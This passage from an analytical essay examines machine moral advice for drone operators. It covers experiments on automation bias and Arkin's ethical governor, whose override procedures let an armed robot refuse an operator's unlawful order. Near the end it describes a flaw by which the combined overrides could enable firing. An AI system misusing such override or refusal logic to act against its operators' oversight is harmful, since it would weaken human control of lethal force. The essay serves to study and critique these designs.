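That condition is a problem on an armed robot, because two operators with different values would receive different advice about the same child. Giubilini and Savulescu would use "moral filters", which a panel of experts would help to set, to limit the criteria that users can enter. An armed force could use the laws of war and its rules of engagement as the filters, and the result would be much like the ethical handrail. However, Giubilini and Savulescu's own filters would stop the software from advising anyone to kill, and they want users to know that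 it cannot advise on how and when to kill. They allow that later software might recognise exceptions, such as killing a person who is about to blow up a building, but by their own account the advisor they describe is unsuitable for the roadside case.

### The argument for machine advice

Their reasons for wanting an advisor still supply much of the case for putting one in a drone's control room. That case has three premises:

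1. Stress and overload distort the operator's judgement.
2. A machine is free of these distortions.
3. The operator can check the machine's advice in time.

The conclusion is that machine advice will improve the operator's decisions.

To support the first premise, Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which people who feared an outcome overestimated its probability. An operator who fears for the convoy may likewise be too quick to see a bomb in a ditch. Much of their evidence comes from civilian life, including a study that linked low blood sugar to aggression between spouses, so the size of the effect on trained operators is a guess. They accept that emotion can also help by drawing attention to something morally important before any reflection begins. Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that people with moral expertise can quickly see the right course in a changing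 situation without laborious calculation. The premise is more convincing for an exhausted operator at the end of a shift than for a good one at the start.

It also supports a simpler kind of help. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, suggest that software could warn people about lack of sleep, exhaustion, a missed meal, heat or noise before they make a decision. An operator warned in time can hand over to a colleague without a machine having to give an opinion about the child.

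The second premise is true in a narrow sense, since software does not get tired or frightened. But it carries its designers' mistakes and assumptions, and Lara and Deckers add that designers may build their own interests into it. A biased program misjudges the road on every drone that runs it, so its errors spread further than those of one biased operator on one shift.

Lara and Deckers also doubt that a computer can respond to a morally important fact that nobody foresaw. They imagine Geoff, a man who eats mussels, finding unknown animals on a beach that look just like mussels. As he is about to boil them, the animals speak to him. Geoff might well stop, whereas a computer that worked from a fixed description of mussels would carry on. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai credit large language models with renewing hope in artificial moral advisors. These models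 weaken Lara and Deckers's objection because they can respond to situations that nobody listed in advance, although a fluent response doesn't prove that the model has picked out what matters.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the weapon and the form of advice. Vallor pointed out in 2013 that several systems already gave their human supervisors only a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and she expected one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of robots. Nobody can check advice in a fraction of a second. An operator with 90 seconds can check a fact by looking at the picture, but checking a recommendation means working out the reasons behind it. Gros and colleagues warn that nobody can trace the reasoning of a robot that has learned its behaviour by trial and reward.

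Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The advice must also be correct often enough, and the operator must follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it doubtful that operators will do this, and only experiments can measure how large the effect is. The argument is strongest when the machine supplies missing facts, which it can often do and the operator can often verify, and weakest when it recommends an act in the bomb version, where nobody can say what a correct recommendation would be.

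### Questions instead of answers

Lara and Deckers think Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor leaves its user too passive. The user chooses some values and then only has to accept or reject each recommendation, without understanding how the values led to it. If the software broke down, the user might decide no better than before using it. People are also unlikely to question their values when a reliable machine keeps giving them advice based on those values.

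They propose a "Socratic" assistant instead. The user first suggests a solution. The software then checks the factual claims, points out vague concepts and gaps in the logic, and sets out the main ethical positions on the issue as well as the common-sense and legal views. The user makes the final decision, and the software can also advise on how to carry it out. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara expanded the idea into a conversational program called SocrAI. A researcher who had analysed the idea told the science magazine Nautilus that nobody had yet developed it commercially.

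Giubilini and Savulescu answer the charge of passivity by arguing that their software will sometimes recommend something that seems wrong to the user, who then has to revise either the principle or the intuition. For example, a person who wants to do the most good might learn that this means giving away most of their income, and decide to give a third.

Neither kind of reflection can be completed in 90 seconds. The convoy would reach the man with the shovel before a Socratic conversation about him was over. Such a conversation would suit training and debriefing much better, when an operator has time to explain why the man looked like a bomber and the software can point out weak steps in the explanation.

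### Deferring to a machine on moral matters

Some philosophers object to taking moral advice on trust from anyone, human or machine. Landes and colleagues explain the objection with two people deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja it is raining and she believes him, she defers to him. If he points at the window instead, she sees the rain for herself. Landes and colleagues call this second way of learning "inspiration", and they want moral advisors to work this way.

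Philosophers have given three reasons against deferring to others on moral questions. Alison Hills argues that someone who knows that an act is wrong, but not why, will handle the next case badly. Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that those who defer are free-riding on other people's efforts. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp both argue that deference hinders virtue, which develops through practice. Hills's reason matters most in practice for the operator watching the road. An operator who held fire only because the software recommended it has learned nothing that will help when another man with a shovel appears, especially if the software is down.

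The objection is limited, though. Landes and colleagues ask whether advice makes people better moral agents, and they set aside whether it leads them to do the right thing. The farmer would care much more about the second question. Soldiers also defer to lawyers on settled law, and few people think worse of them for it. If a warning stops an operator from shooting the man with his hands up, the operator's lack of insight matters little by comparison. Deference is more troubling in the bomb version, because "the robot recommended it" gives no reason for preferring the soldiers' lives.

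Phrasing advice as a question does not guarantee that the operator will think. Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak?" can be a disguised instruction, and "are you sure you want to fire?" could easily become one. But operators who do not take the software seriously will ignore even its good questions.

### Losing the skill

Vallor worries that a whole profession could lose its moral skill over many years if machines take over soldiers' judgements. She follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire moral skill by making decisions repeatedly and being corrected by others who already have it. Soldiers would lose that practice if machines made the judgements for them. She calls this moral deskilling and compares it with the loss of skill among machinists after automatic machine tools were introduced.

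Approving or vetoing a machine's choice takes a narrower set of skills than making the choice. Vallor asks how a supervisor could become qualified to overrule a kind of decision that humans no longer regularly make. This problem also challenges the third premise of the argument for machine advice, because operators who rely on the advice longest may become least able to check it.

She accepts that whether technology deskills people is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on the technology and how people use it. She offers no measurements from armed forces. Computers have also freed many workers from dull tasks for more demanding ones. She would prefer to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave soldiers plenty of decisions elsewhere. She would also use artificial intelligence to show soldiers the morally important features of a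 battlefield, or to give them feedback on how well their habits match norms such as restraint. She is doubtful about simulators because decisions made in them may lack the moral weight of real ones.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with Vallor about where the loss is most likely to begin. He argues that technology is more likely to change what institutions can do than to stop the individuals in them from developing moral traits. For instance, an army might stop sending lawyers to its control rooms because every drone now carries a checklist. Its operators could be as conscientious as before but would have no lawyer to call about the man at the roadside.

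## What machine advice does to moral decisions: the experiments

Experiments on machine advice test for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a child at the roadside whom the software did not mark. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong guidance, for example by firing at a farmer whose shovel the software has labelled a weapon. The paper also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than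 with one whose accuracy varied. The rare mistakes of an accurate machine can therefore be more dangerous, because people stop looking for them.

All of these terms make sense only if the advice is either right or wrong. In the bomb version of the roadside case, nobody can say which it is, so an experiment on that kind of decision can show whether people change their minds but not whether they were right to do so.

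### Sixty-two cadets and a mission assistant

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, worked with a mission assistant for three months during a course in military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot assistant and 21 to a human one. The robot was a Furhat, a humanlike head on a white base, which stood beside the mission displays in a simulated command centre. Both kinds of assistant had the same job of gathering intelligence, validating targets and analysing threats.

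After a final simulation, each cadet answered a question about a war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. There were five possible answers.

| Score | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

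The cadets answered three times. They first answered without advice. They then read a recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, answered again and explained their answer. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die, and the cadets answered and explained their answer once more.

"Minimise total deaths" sounds humane, but on this scale it means choosing 5, which kills every civilian. The dilemma comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. In their version, country A is certain to win a long war against country B. If A fights on with conventional weapons, six million soldiers will die, all of them conscripts. If A bombs B's civilians, B will surrender sooner, and every four civilian deaths will save about six soldiers.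 When x million civilians die, the total number of deaths in millions is therefore:

x + (6 − 1.5x) = 6 − 0.5x

The total falls steadily from 6 million, when no civilians die, to 4 million, when 4 million civilians die. Five evenly spaced options would give totals of 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 million, so the cadets' table looks like a rounded version of these figures. The rounding matters a little, because a cadet who looked only at the totals would have seen no lives saved by moving from option 1 to option 2, or from option 3 to option 4.

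Guzmán and colleagues point out that the Geneva rules prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians, so in their version of the dilemma every option except the one that spares all civilians is a clear violation, however many soldiers it saves. Tossell and colleagues rewrote the dilemma as a shorter story about a conventional conflict. If the civilians in it still died from deliberate bombing, the assistant first recommended a war crime on an enormous scale. The experiment would then have tested whether cadets resist unlawful advice, although the question was framed as one of weighing lives.

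### How the cadets' answers moved

Before any advice, the cadets leaned towards protecting civilians. The median score was 2, and 61% chose one of the three compromises.

After the advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 participants changed their answer: 20 of the 41 with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%). The median rose to 3. The overall movement was clearly towards the advice, although the test statistics imply that at least one of the 30 moved away from it.

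After the advice to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, including all 10 in the human group. Six cadets who had not changed theirs before also did so. All 34 changes were towards fewer civilian deaths, and the median fell back to 2. The other 26 cadets gave the same answer all three times.

Nineteen cadets gave a final answer closer to protecting civilians than their first, one gave a final answer further from it, and about two-thirds gave the same first and last answer. The difference between first and last answers was statistically significant.

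Tossell and colleagues emphasise that of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first advice, 16 later returned to it and 14 did not. They say the 14 integrated the new advice into a lasting change. But only one cadet in the whole study ended with a higher score than at the start, so at least 13 of the 14 finished closer to protecting civilians than they had begun. Hardly any of the shift towards fewer total deaths lasted. The lasting change, if it was one, almost always matched the recommendation the cadets had read most recently.

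Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as human advisors. The two groups behaved alike, and no test found a significant difference between them, but a small sample can miss a real difference. For this reason, the researchers planned an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.75 points on the five-point scale would be too small to matter, but they do not report the test's result.

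In a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of cadets who changed their answers after the first advice runs from about 25 percentage points lower with the robot than with the human to about 27 points higher. The study therefore gives good evidence that cadets change their answers after a robot's advice, but weak evidence about how a robot's influence compares with a person's.

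### The reasons the cadets gave

Two raters sorted the cadets' written explanations into four themes, and a cadet could mention more than one. The table gives the share of each group that mentioned each theme.

| Reason | Robot group, after advice to minimise total deaths | Robot group, after advice to protect civilians | Human group, after advice to minimise total deaths | Human group, after advice to protect civilians |
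|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives or the mission | 49% | 22% | 43% | 38% |
| Duty to protect civilians | 34% | 59% | 29% | 52% |
| Trust in the assistant | 20% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Soldiers' duty to bear the risk | 15% | 29% | 14% | 29% |

The cadets' reasons changed along with the advice. Several wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not, an argument that would not apply to the conscripts in the original dilemma. Some looked for a middle course. One wanted to reduce the total but chose the next-best option because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

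Many in the robot group doubted that their assistant understood morality at all. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and another found the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Nobody in the human group doubted their advisor's capacity for moral reasoning, though one called him an idiot. Yet the robot group changed their answers about as often as the human group. The distrust of machine morality that surveys often find may therefore be a poor predictor of how people behave once a machine has made a recommendation.

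Fewer than one cadet in ten wrote that they were simply doing what the assistant had recommended. Tossell and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations rather than producing blind obedience. They may be right, but people's explanations of their own choices are weak evidence here. The assistant gave a reason for its recommendation, and a cadet who had merely complied could easily repeat that reason, writing, for example, "This option has the lowest number of deaths."

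### Other explanations for the cadets' changes

Tossell and colleagues call the cadets' return towards civilian protection a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with an advisor. A simpler explanation is that the cadets followed whichever advice came last. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because every cadet received the recommendations in the same order and the later one favoured the side most of them had started on. Giving half the cadets the civilian-protection advice first could have separated the explanations, because cadets reasserting their own values would then have resisted the later advice to sacrifice civilians instead of following it.

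The study also had no comparison group that answered three times without advice. Some people change an answer when asked again because the repetition suggests that the first answer was wrong. The cadets, who were students answering a survey at the end of a course, may also have guessed that the researchers wanted to see answers change. A comparison group would have shown how many of the 30 changes came from the advice itself.

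The effect of the three months of teamwork is also unclear, because no cadets received advice from an assistant they had just met. Both groups read the same written recommendations, so cadets may have responded to the text and hardly thought about who had sent it. One member of the human group could not remember who the assistant was.

The cadets' dilemma was hypothetical. It involved millions of deaths, and they chose among five clearly defined options with known totals. An operator watching a country road from above who sees a child on the screen has 90 seconds to decide and no table of outcomes. Real stakes would probably make some operators more resistant to advice, while the shortage of time might make others more dependent on it.

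### Random advice about whom to kill

In the farmer version of the roadside case, a person can be right or wrong about a fact, so an experiment on that kind of decision can measure whether advice helps. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had earlier tested people on a similar task with a robot that gave random advice.

Participants imagined controlling a drone that visited 12 places. At each place, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during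 the task whether any of their answers had been correct.

Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the final decision belonged to the participant.

| | Experiment 1, mostly students in a laboratory | Experiment 2, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
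| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up with the right answer less than half the time. When the robot agreed, almost everybody kept their answer and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement carried no information.

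The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, people reversed their identifications in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 69% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65% with a machine that only displayed text. An army could not make operators much more careful by giving its software a plain interface.

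Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100) than those who switched (about 49). Participants were also less likely to switch if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, but switching was more reasonable than it looks. The participants did not know that the advice was random, and most were unsure of their own memory. Few people would notice during 12 hurried decisions that the robot disagreed suspiciously often. Someone who is right 72% of the time, working with an independent robot that is right 90% of the time, should expect agreement in about 8 of 12 cases, and the random robot agreed in about 6.

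The participants also could not check the advice, because the symbols had disappeared. An operator in the farmer version can look at the man again, so the results may not apply to advice that the operator can verify. Holbrook and colleagues also did not intend the task to reproduce real target identification.

The participants in these experiments were civilians, and soldiers sometimes answer moral questions differently. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment, without machine advice, in which participants played a commander deciding whether to admit civilians fleeing shelling into a camp. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused entry. This difference is a good reason to test reliance on machines with military participants too.

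### Military training and reliance on advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. The public's answers came from a survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 and published in 2024. In the full survey, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. It did not simply fall as experience with AI rose.

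Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each advisor as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether its advice was correct. Control trials had no advice.

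The cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public did. The paper's summary figures are 14% of advised trials for cadets and 23% for the public, while a later comparison gives 6.5% and 11.6%. These rates include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant, so they are not comparable with the reversal rates in Holbrook's experiments.

On the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against a guide, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 9% of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to such errors, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain why. The cadets were also more sceptical of the technology, with more of them disagreeing than agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public.

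Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time pressure, they were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Cadets who knew the answer could ignore bad advice without any special understanding of AI, while members of the public who were guessing had good reason to listen to anyone. The surveys also took place three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who received a small course credit. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

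The finding about labels deserves more caution than Kahn and colleagues give it. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the advisor as well tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisors. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the researchers randomised correctness separately, so the advisor labelled well tested was no more accurate than the other. If an operator trusts software because a contractor calls it "extensively tested", how well calibrated that trust is depends on the contractor's honesty.

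### Patriot and the Vincennes

People have also died after operators relied on a machine's classification. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

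These are errors of commission, and nobody involved faced a clash of moral rules. Firing would have been an easy decision if the classifications had been correct. The cases also show why "check the machine's output" can be poor advice on its own. A crew that believes a missile is approaching has very little time, and most of what it knows about the target comes from the system that misclassified it. The cases don't show how often the crews would have made such mistakes without the machine.

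Rejecting a machine's correct output can also be deadly. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Training crews to distrust their machines might have prevented the deaths over Iraq, but it would have been the wrong training for the crew of the Vincennes.

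### Feeling responsible for the decision

Advice may also affect how much an operator feels that a decision is theirs, even when it does not change the decision. Psychologists study this through the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

Psychologists measure the sense of agency in two ways, which need not agree. For an explicit measure, they ask people how responsible they feel. For an implicit measure, they use indirect evidence, for example by having people estimate the time between their action and its result. They take a shorter estimate as a sign of stronger agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, which studied people who delivered painful shocks either freely or under orders, used both measures and notes that they reflect different levels of how people represent their own actions.

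In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. Their implicit sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases, but the responsibility they explicitly reported fell when they worked with either of two AIs. A cadet might therefore act with a strong sense of control over a hard decision and still report less responsibility for it because a machine took part.

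The same Belgian group then added time pressure to a similar drone task, testing 36 cadets and officers in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). An attack was clearly justified in some trials and clearly wrong in others. In the moral trials, an attack would remove enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire might endanger allied troops, much as in the bomb version of the roadside case. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI.

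| Condition | Average felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small. A six-point drop on a 200-point scale is slight, and participants still felt largely responsible. Under time pressure, their sense of responsibility also fell in the moral trials, from 73.8 to 70.3.

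Salatino and colleagues predicted that people with less time would rely more on the AI, but they report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected how often people attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the moral ones. The researchers still suggest that the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure support the idea of overreliance. The ratings cannot show that, because a person can feel less responsible for a decision without having copied it from a machine, perhaps just from having made it in a hurry.

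A 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, cited by Salatino and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about time. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice, and they caught fewer of the machine's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. If that result carries over to weapons, operators most need protection from bad advice when time is short, which is also when fast advice is most attractive.

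An operator's sense of responsibility can differ from their actual responsibility. Still, an operator who feels that a strike is partly the software's decision may be less inclined to look at the picture again before firing.

### Influence and improvement

In these experiments, students, online volunteers and cadets all changed some of their answers after machine advice, on questions of fact and on a question of value. In the cadet study, distrust of machine morality did not prevent this. How often people changed their answers depended heavily on the task and on how sure they already were.

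Whether the changes improved their decisions depends on the advice. The people in Holbrook's laboratory did much worse when they gave way to a robot that advised them at random. If they had instead worked with an independent robot that was right 90% of the time, and had still reversed their answers in 58% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to more than 82%.

No such calculation is possible for the cadets, because there was no agreed way to score their answers. But their study does show, in one respect, that advice changed answers without improving them. The recommendations contained no new facts about the war and only directed attention to one of two numbers the cadets already had. The median answer moved towards sacrificing civilians and then back again. If one of these shifts improved the cadets' judgements, the other made them worse.

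The cadets may have thought harder because they had heard both sides. Their explanations mentioned more than one consideration, and a person can reason better without reaching a different answer. Testing this would require a measure of reasoning that does not depend on whether people changed their choice.

Improvement is easiest to measure when an operator is about to break a clear rule, as in the surrender version of the roadside case. Researchers could count how often operators fire at a man with his hands up, with and without a warning from the robot. In the farmer version, they could count how many farmers and bombers the operator identifies correctly. None of the experiments described here measured whether a warning stops an operator from breaking a clear rule.

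The bomb version would need other measures. Researchers could record whether advised operators notice more options, such as warning the convoy, and whether they can defend their choice to a colleague who disagrees. They could also give different operators the same arguments in opposite orders. If the operators' decision about whether the child lives depends on the order, the advice has influenced them without helping them weigh the arguments.

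## Refusing an order, and the operator's power to override

An operator can read every warning on the screen and still order a drone to fire at a man with his hands up. The drone can then protect him only by not firing. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a detailed design for a robot that can refuse such an order. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

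Arkin designed the ethical governor for a robot that picks its own targets, so the proposal to attack normally comes from the robot's control software. The governor could also check an operator's order. In both cases, it sits between the proposed attack and the weapons, and it can allow the attack, change how the robot carries it out, or stop it.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a check that runs roughly as follows:

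1. The governor receives a proposed lethal action, such as an attack on a convoy.
2. It turns sensor data and mission details into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders allow attacks) or "the target is near a hospital". If the robot is not certain enough what the target is, it does not attack, but it can move to get a better view.
3. It checks the forbidding constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, the attack stops.
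4. It checks the obligating constraints from the rules of engagement. If none of them applies, the attack stops, even if it would be lawful.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and release point that keep this harm within a limit. If there is none, the attack stops.
6. It permits or suppresses the attack. If it suppresses the attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the operator or the robot can plan something else.

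The whole test fits on one line:

fire = I and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ) and P

I means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition the attack would violate, each O is an obligation in force, and P means a proportionate way to attack exists. A single prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations, as it does in law. Requiring an obligation makes the robot stricter than the law and would block a lawful shot at a kind of attacker nobody had listed before take-off.

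The limit on civilian harm depends on how important the target is. Arkin's prototype used a scale of military necessity from 1 to 5, with invented values:

| Military necessity | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

In the surrender version of the roadside case, a prohibition applies, so the governor stops the shot and notifies friendly forces to take the man prisoner. In the bomb version, the outcome depends on the table's rating for the protection of convoys, which somebody set without knowing about this child. If the rating is 5, the child's death cannot stop the strike, and if it is 1, the child's death always stops it.

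### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. One scenario, also used in the responsibility advisor's trial, was a Taliban gathering in a cemetery. The fighters were inside a kill zone, but the governor stopped the attack because firing near cultural property was prohibited.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied, and the rules of engagement required attacks on enemy convoys. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It then permitted the release of a 500-pound bomb at a point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

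The governor did what its programmers intended in both tests. But those programmers had chosen the rules, the numbers and the scenarios, and the aircraft identified its targets correctly. The tests therefore show that the logic works, not that a robot could use it on a real road.

The taxi case also shows a weakness in how the program chooses a weapon. The program tries the most effective weapon first and considers a weaker one only if no release point for the first is acceptable. In the invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90% chance of success against a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could harm them only up to 20 feet away. The aircraft carried four of these missiles, which would have had a 59% chance of at least one success if each shot was independent. The program never compared firing all four with dropping the bomb,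 because it had already found an acceptable release point for the bomb. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon and seems to require that comparison.

### Stopping fire and insisting on fire

An override can work in either direction. Arkin and colleagues let the operator stop an attack at once from the console, without a second person or any explanation beforehand. Insisting on fire after the governor has refused is deliberately much harder:

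- The screen lists each constraint that the shot would violate, with the reason and any relevant expert opinion. The operator can read on down to the law itself.
- The operator ticks off each violation separately, which records that they understand it and accept responsibility.
- Two people authorise the shot with separate codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior.
- The system logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities. The design also calls for a message to military lawyers and to international authorities.

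Even then, Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using this override, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out so that the robot could err only by failing to fire.

Their logic for combining the two overrides could enable the weapon after the operator has tried to stop it. An override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so it turns "fire" into "do not fire" and vice versa. Suppose the governor permits an attack on the man at the roadside and the operator overrides it to stop the shot. The man then raises his hands, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it now reverses "do not fire" and enables the weapon. The rule requiring two people should prevent this, but only if engineers build it as a separate check. A stop button that always prevents firing would be safer.

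Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also designed a form of refusal that depends on earlier events in the mission. After each attack, the robot compares the actual damage with its own estimate. Unexpected civilian deaths or damage raise a number that the researchers call "guilt", although they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive, and eventually can't use any until people have reviewed the mission. Operators might be able to override these restrictions too, if they explicitly accept responsibility. The restrictions limit the harm from a robot that is making bad estimates, but they could also leave a convoy unprotected because of an unrelated mistake an hour earlier.

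### Walzer's four cases

Arkin and colleagues base the case for a firing override on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who described four ways in which people treat the laws of war under pressure:

- They ignore the laws because breaking them seems to do more good.
- They let the laws erode because their cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less.
- They keep the laws strictly, whatever the consequences.
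- They set the laws aside, but only in the face of an imminent catastrophe.

Arkin and colleagues hold that a robot should always follow the laws of war strictly, and that only humans may set them aside to avert a catastrophe. Walzer holds that people keep their rights even when someone overrides them, so whoever does so must accept the guilt. A machine cannot accept guilt in this sense, which is a good reason not to let it decide whether to override those rights.

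The override procedure fits this argument poorly. It does not require the operator to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so two people who have come to place little value on enemy lives could use it just as easily. The deaths of four soldiers in a truck would be a terrible loss, but if that counted as a catastrophe, the exception would apply in almost any battle. People much more senior than those in the control room would decide how to respond to a catastrophe on Walzer's scale.

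Operators would more often need an override to correct the robot's factual mistakes than to set the law aside. For example, an operator might insist on firing when the software has detected raised hands but the man is about to throw a grenade. The two kinds of override need different procedures. To correct a fact, the operator should have to state what the robot has misread, which another person can check against the video. Having the operator tick a box to accept a violation of the law would misrecord what happened.

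### The soldier's duty to refuse

Soldiers are required to obey only lawful orders. Under the military doctrine that Arkin and colleagues cite, a soldier can plead that he was following orders unless he knew they were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lawyers call orders that fail this test manifestly unlawful. In Arkin and colleagues' account of the Nuremberg trials, the plea also required the soldier to believe that the act was morally and legally permissible and the only morally reasonable course open to him.

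The order to shoot the man with his hands up is manifestly unlawful, so a soldier at the roadside would have to refuse it. If a drone replaces that soldier, the order goes straight from the operator to the weapon, leaving one fewer person who might refuse. A governor partly restores that check.

Arkin and colleagues ask whether a robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with an "unequivocal yes." The people who build and deploy the robot can have a duty to make it refuse, although the robot itself cannot have a duty in the way a soldier does.

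The soldier's test also suggests limits on when the robot should refuse. In the farmer version, the robot cannot tell from the picture alone whether the order is unlawful, because the operator may have heard something over the radio. The robot could hold fire for a few seconds and ask what the operator knows. In the bomb version, the order may well be lawful, so the robot should not refuse it.

A robot's refusal is more dependable than a soldier's because the robot does not fear punishment or the contempt of its comrades. But its governor can refuse only the orders that its constraints cover, while a soldier can also refuse an order that is plainly wrong in a way no one foresaw.

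### How many refusals would be right

The number of wrong refusals depends on how many unlawful orders the operators give, as well as on the robot's accuracy. Suppose operators give 1,000 orders to fire, of which 20 are unlawful. The robot refuses 90% of the unlawful orders, but also refuses 5% of the lawful ones by mistake. It refuses 18 unlawful orders and 49 lawful ones. If 200 of the orders are unlawful, the same robot refuses 180 unlawful orders and 40 lawful ones.

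| | 20 unlawful orders | 200 unlawful orders |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders stopped | 18 | 180 |
| Unlawful orders let through | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful orders stopped by mistake | 49 | 40 |
| Share of stops that are right | 27% | 82% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a test of the robot's accuracy is not enough. In a disciplined force, the robot catches almost every unlawful order, yet nearly three-quarters of its refusals are wrong. For half of its refusals to be right, about 53 in every 1,000 orders would have to be unlawful.

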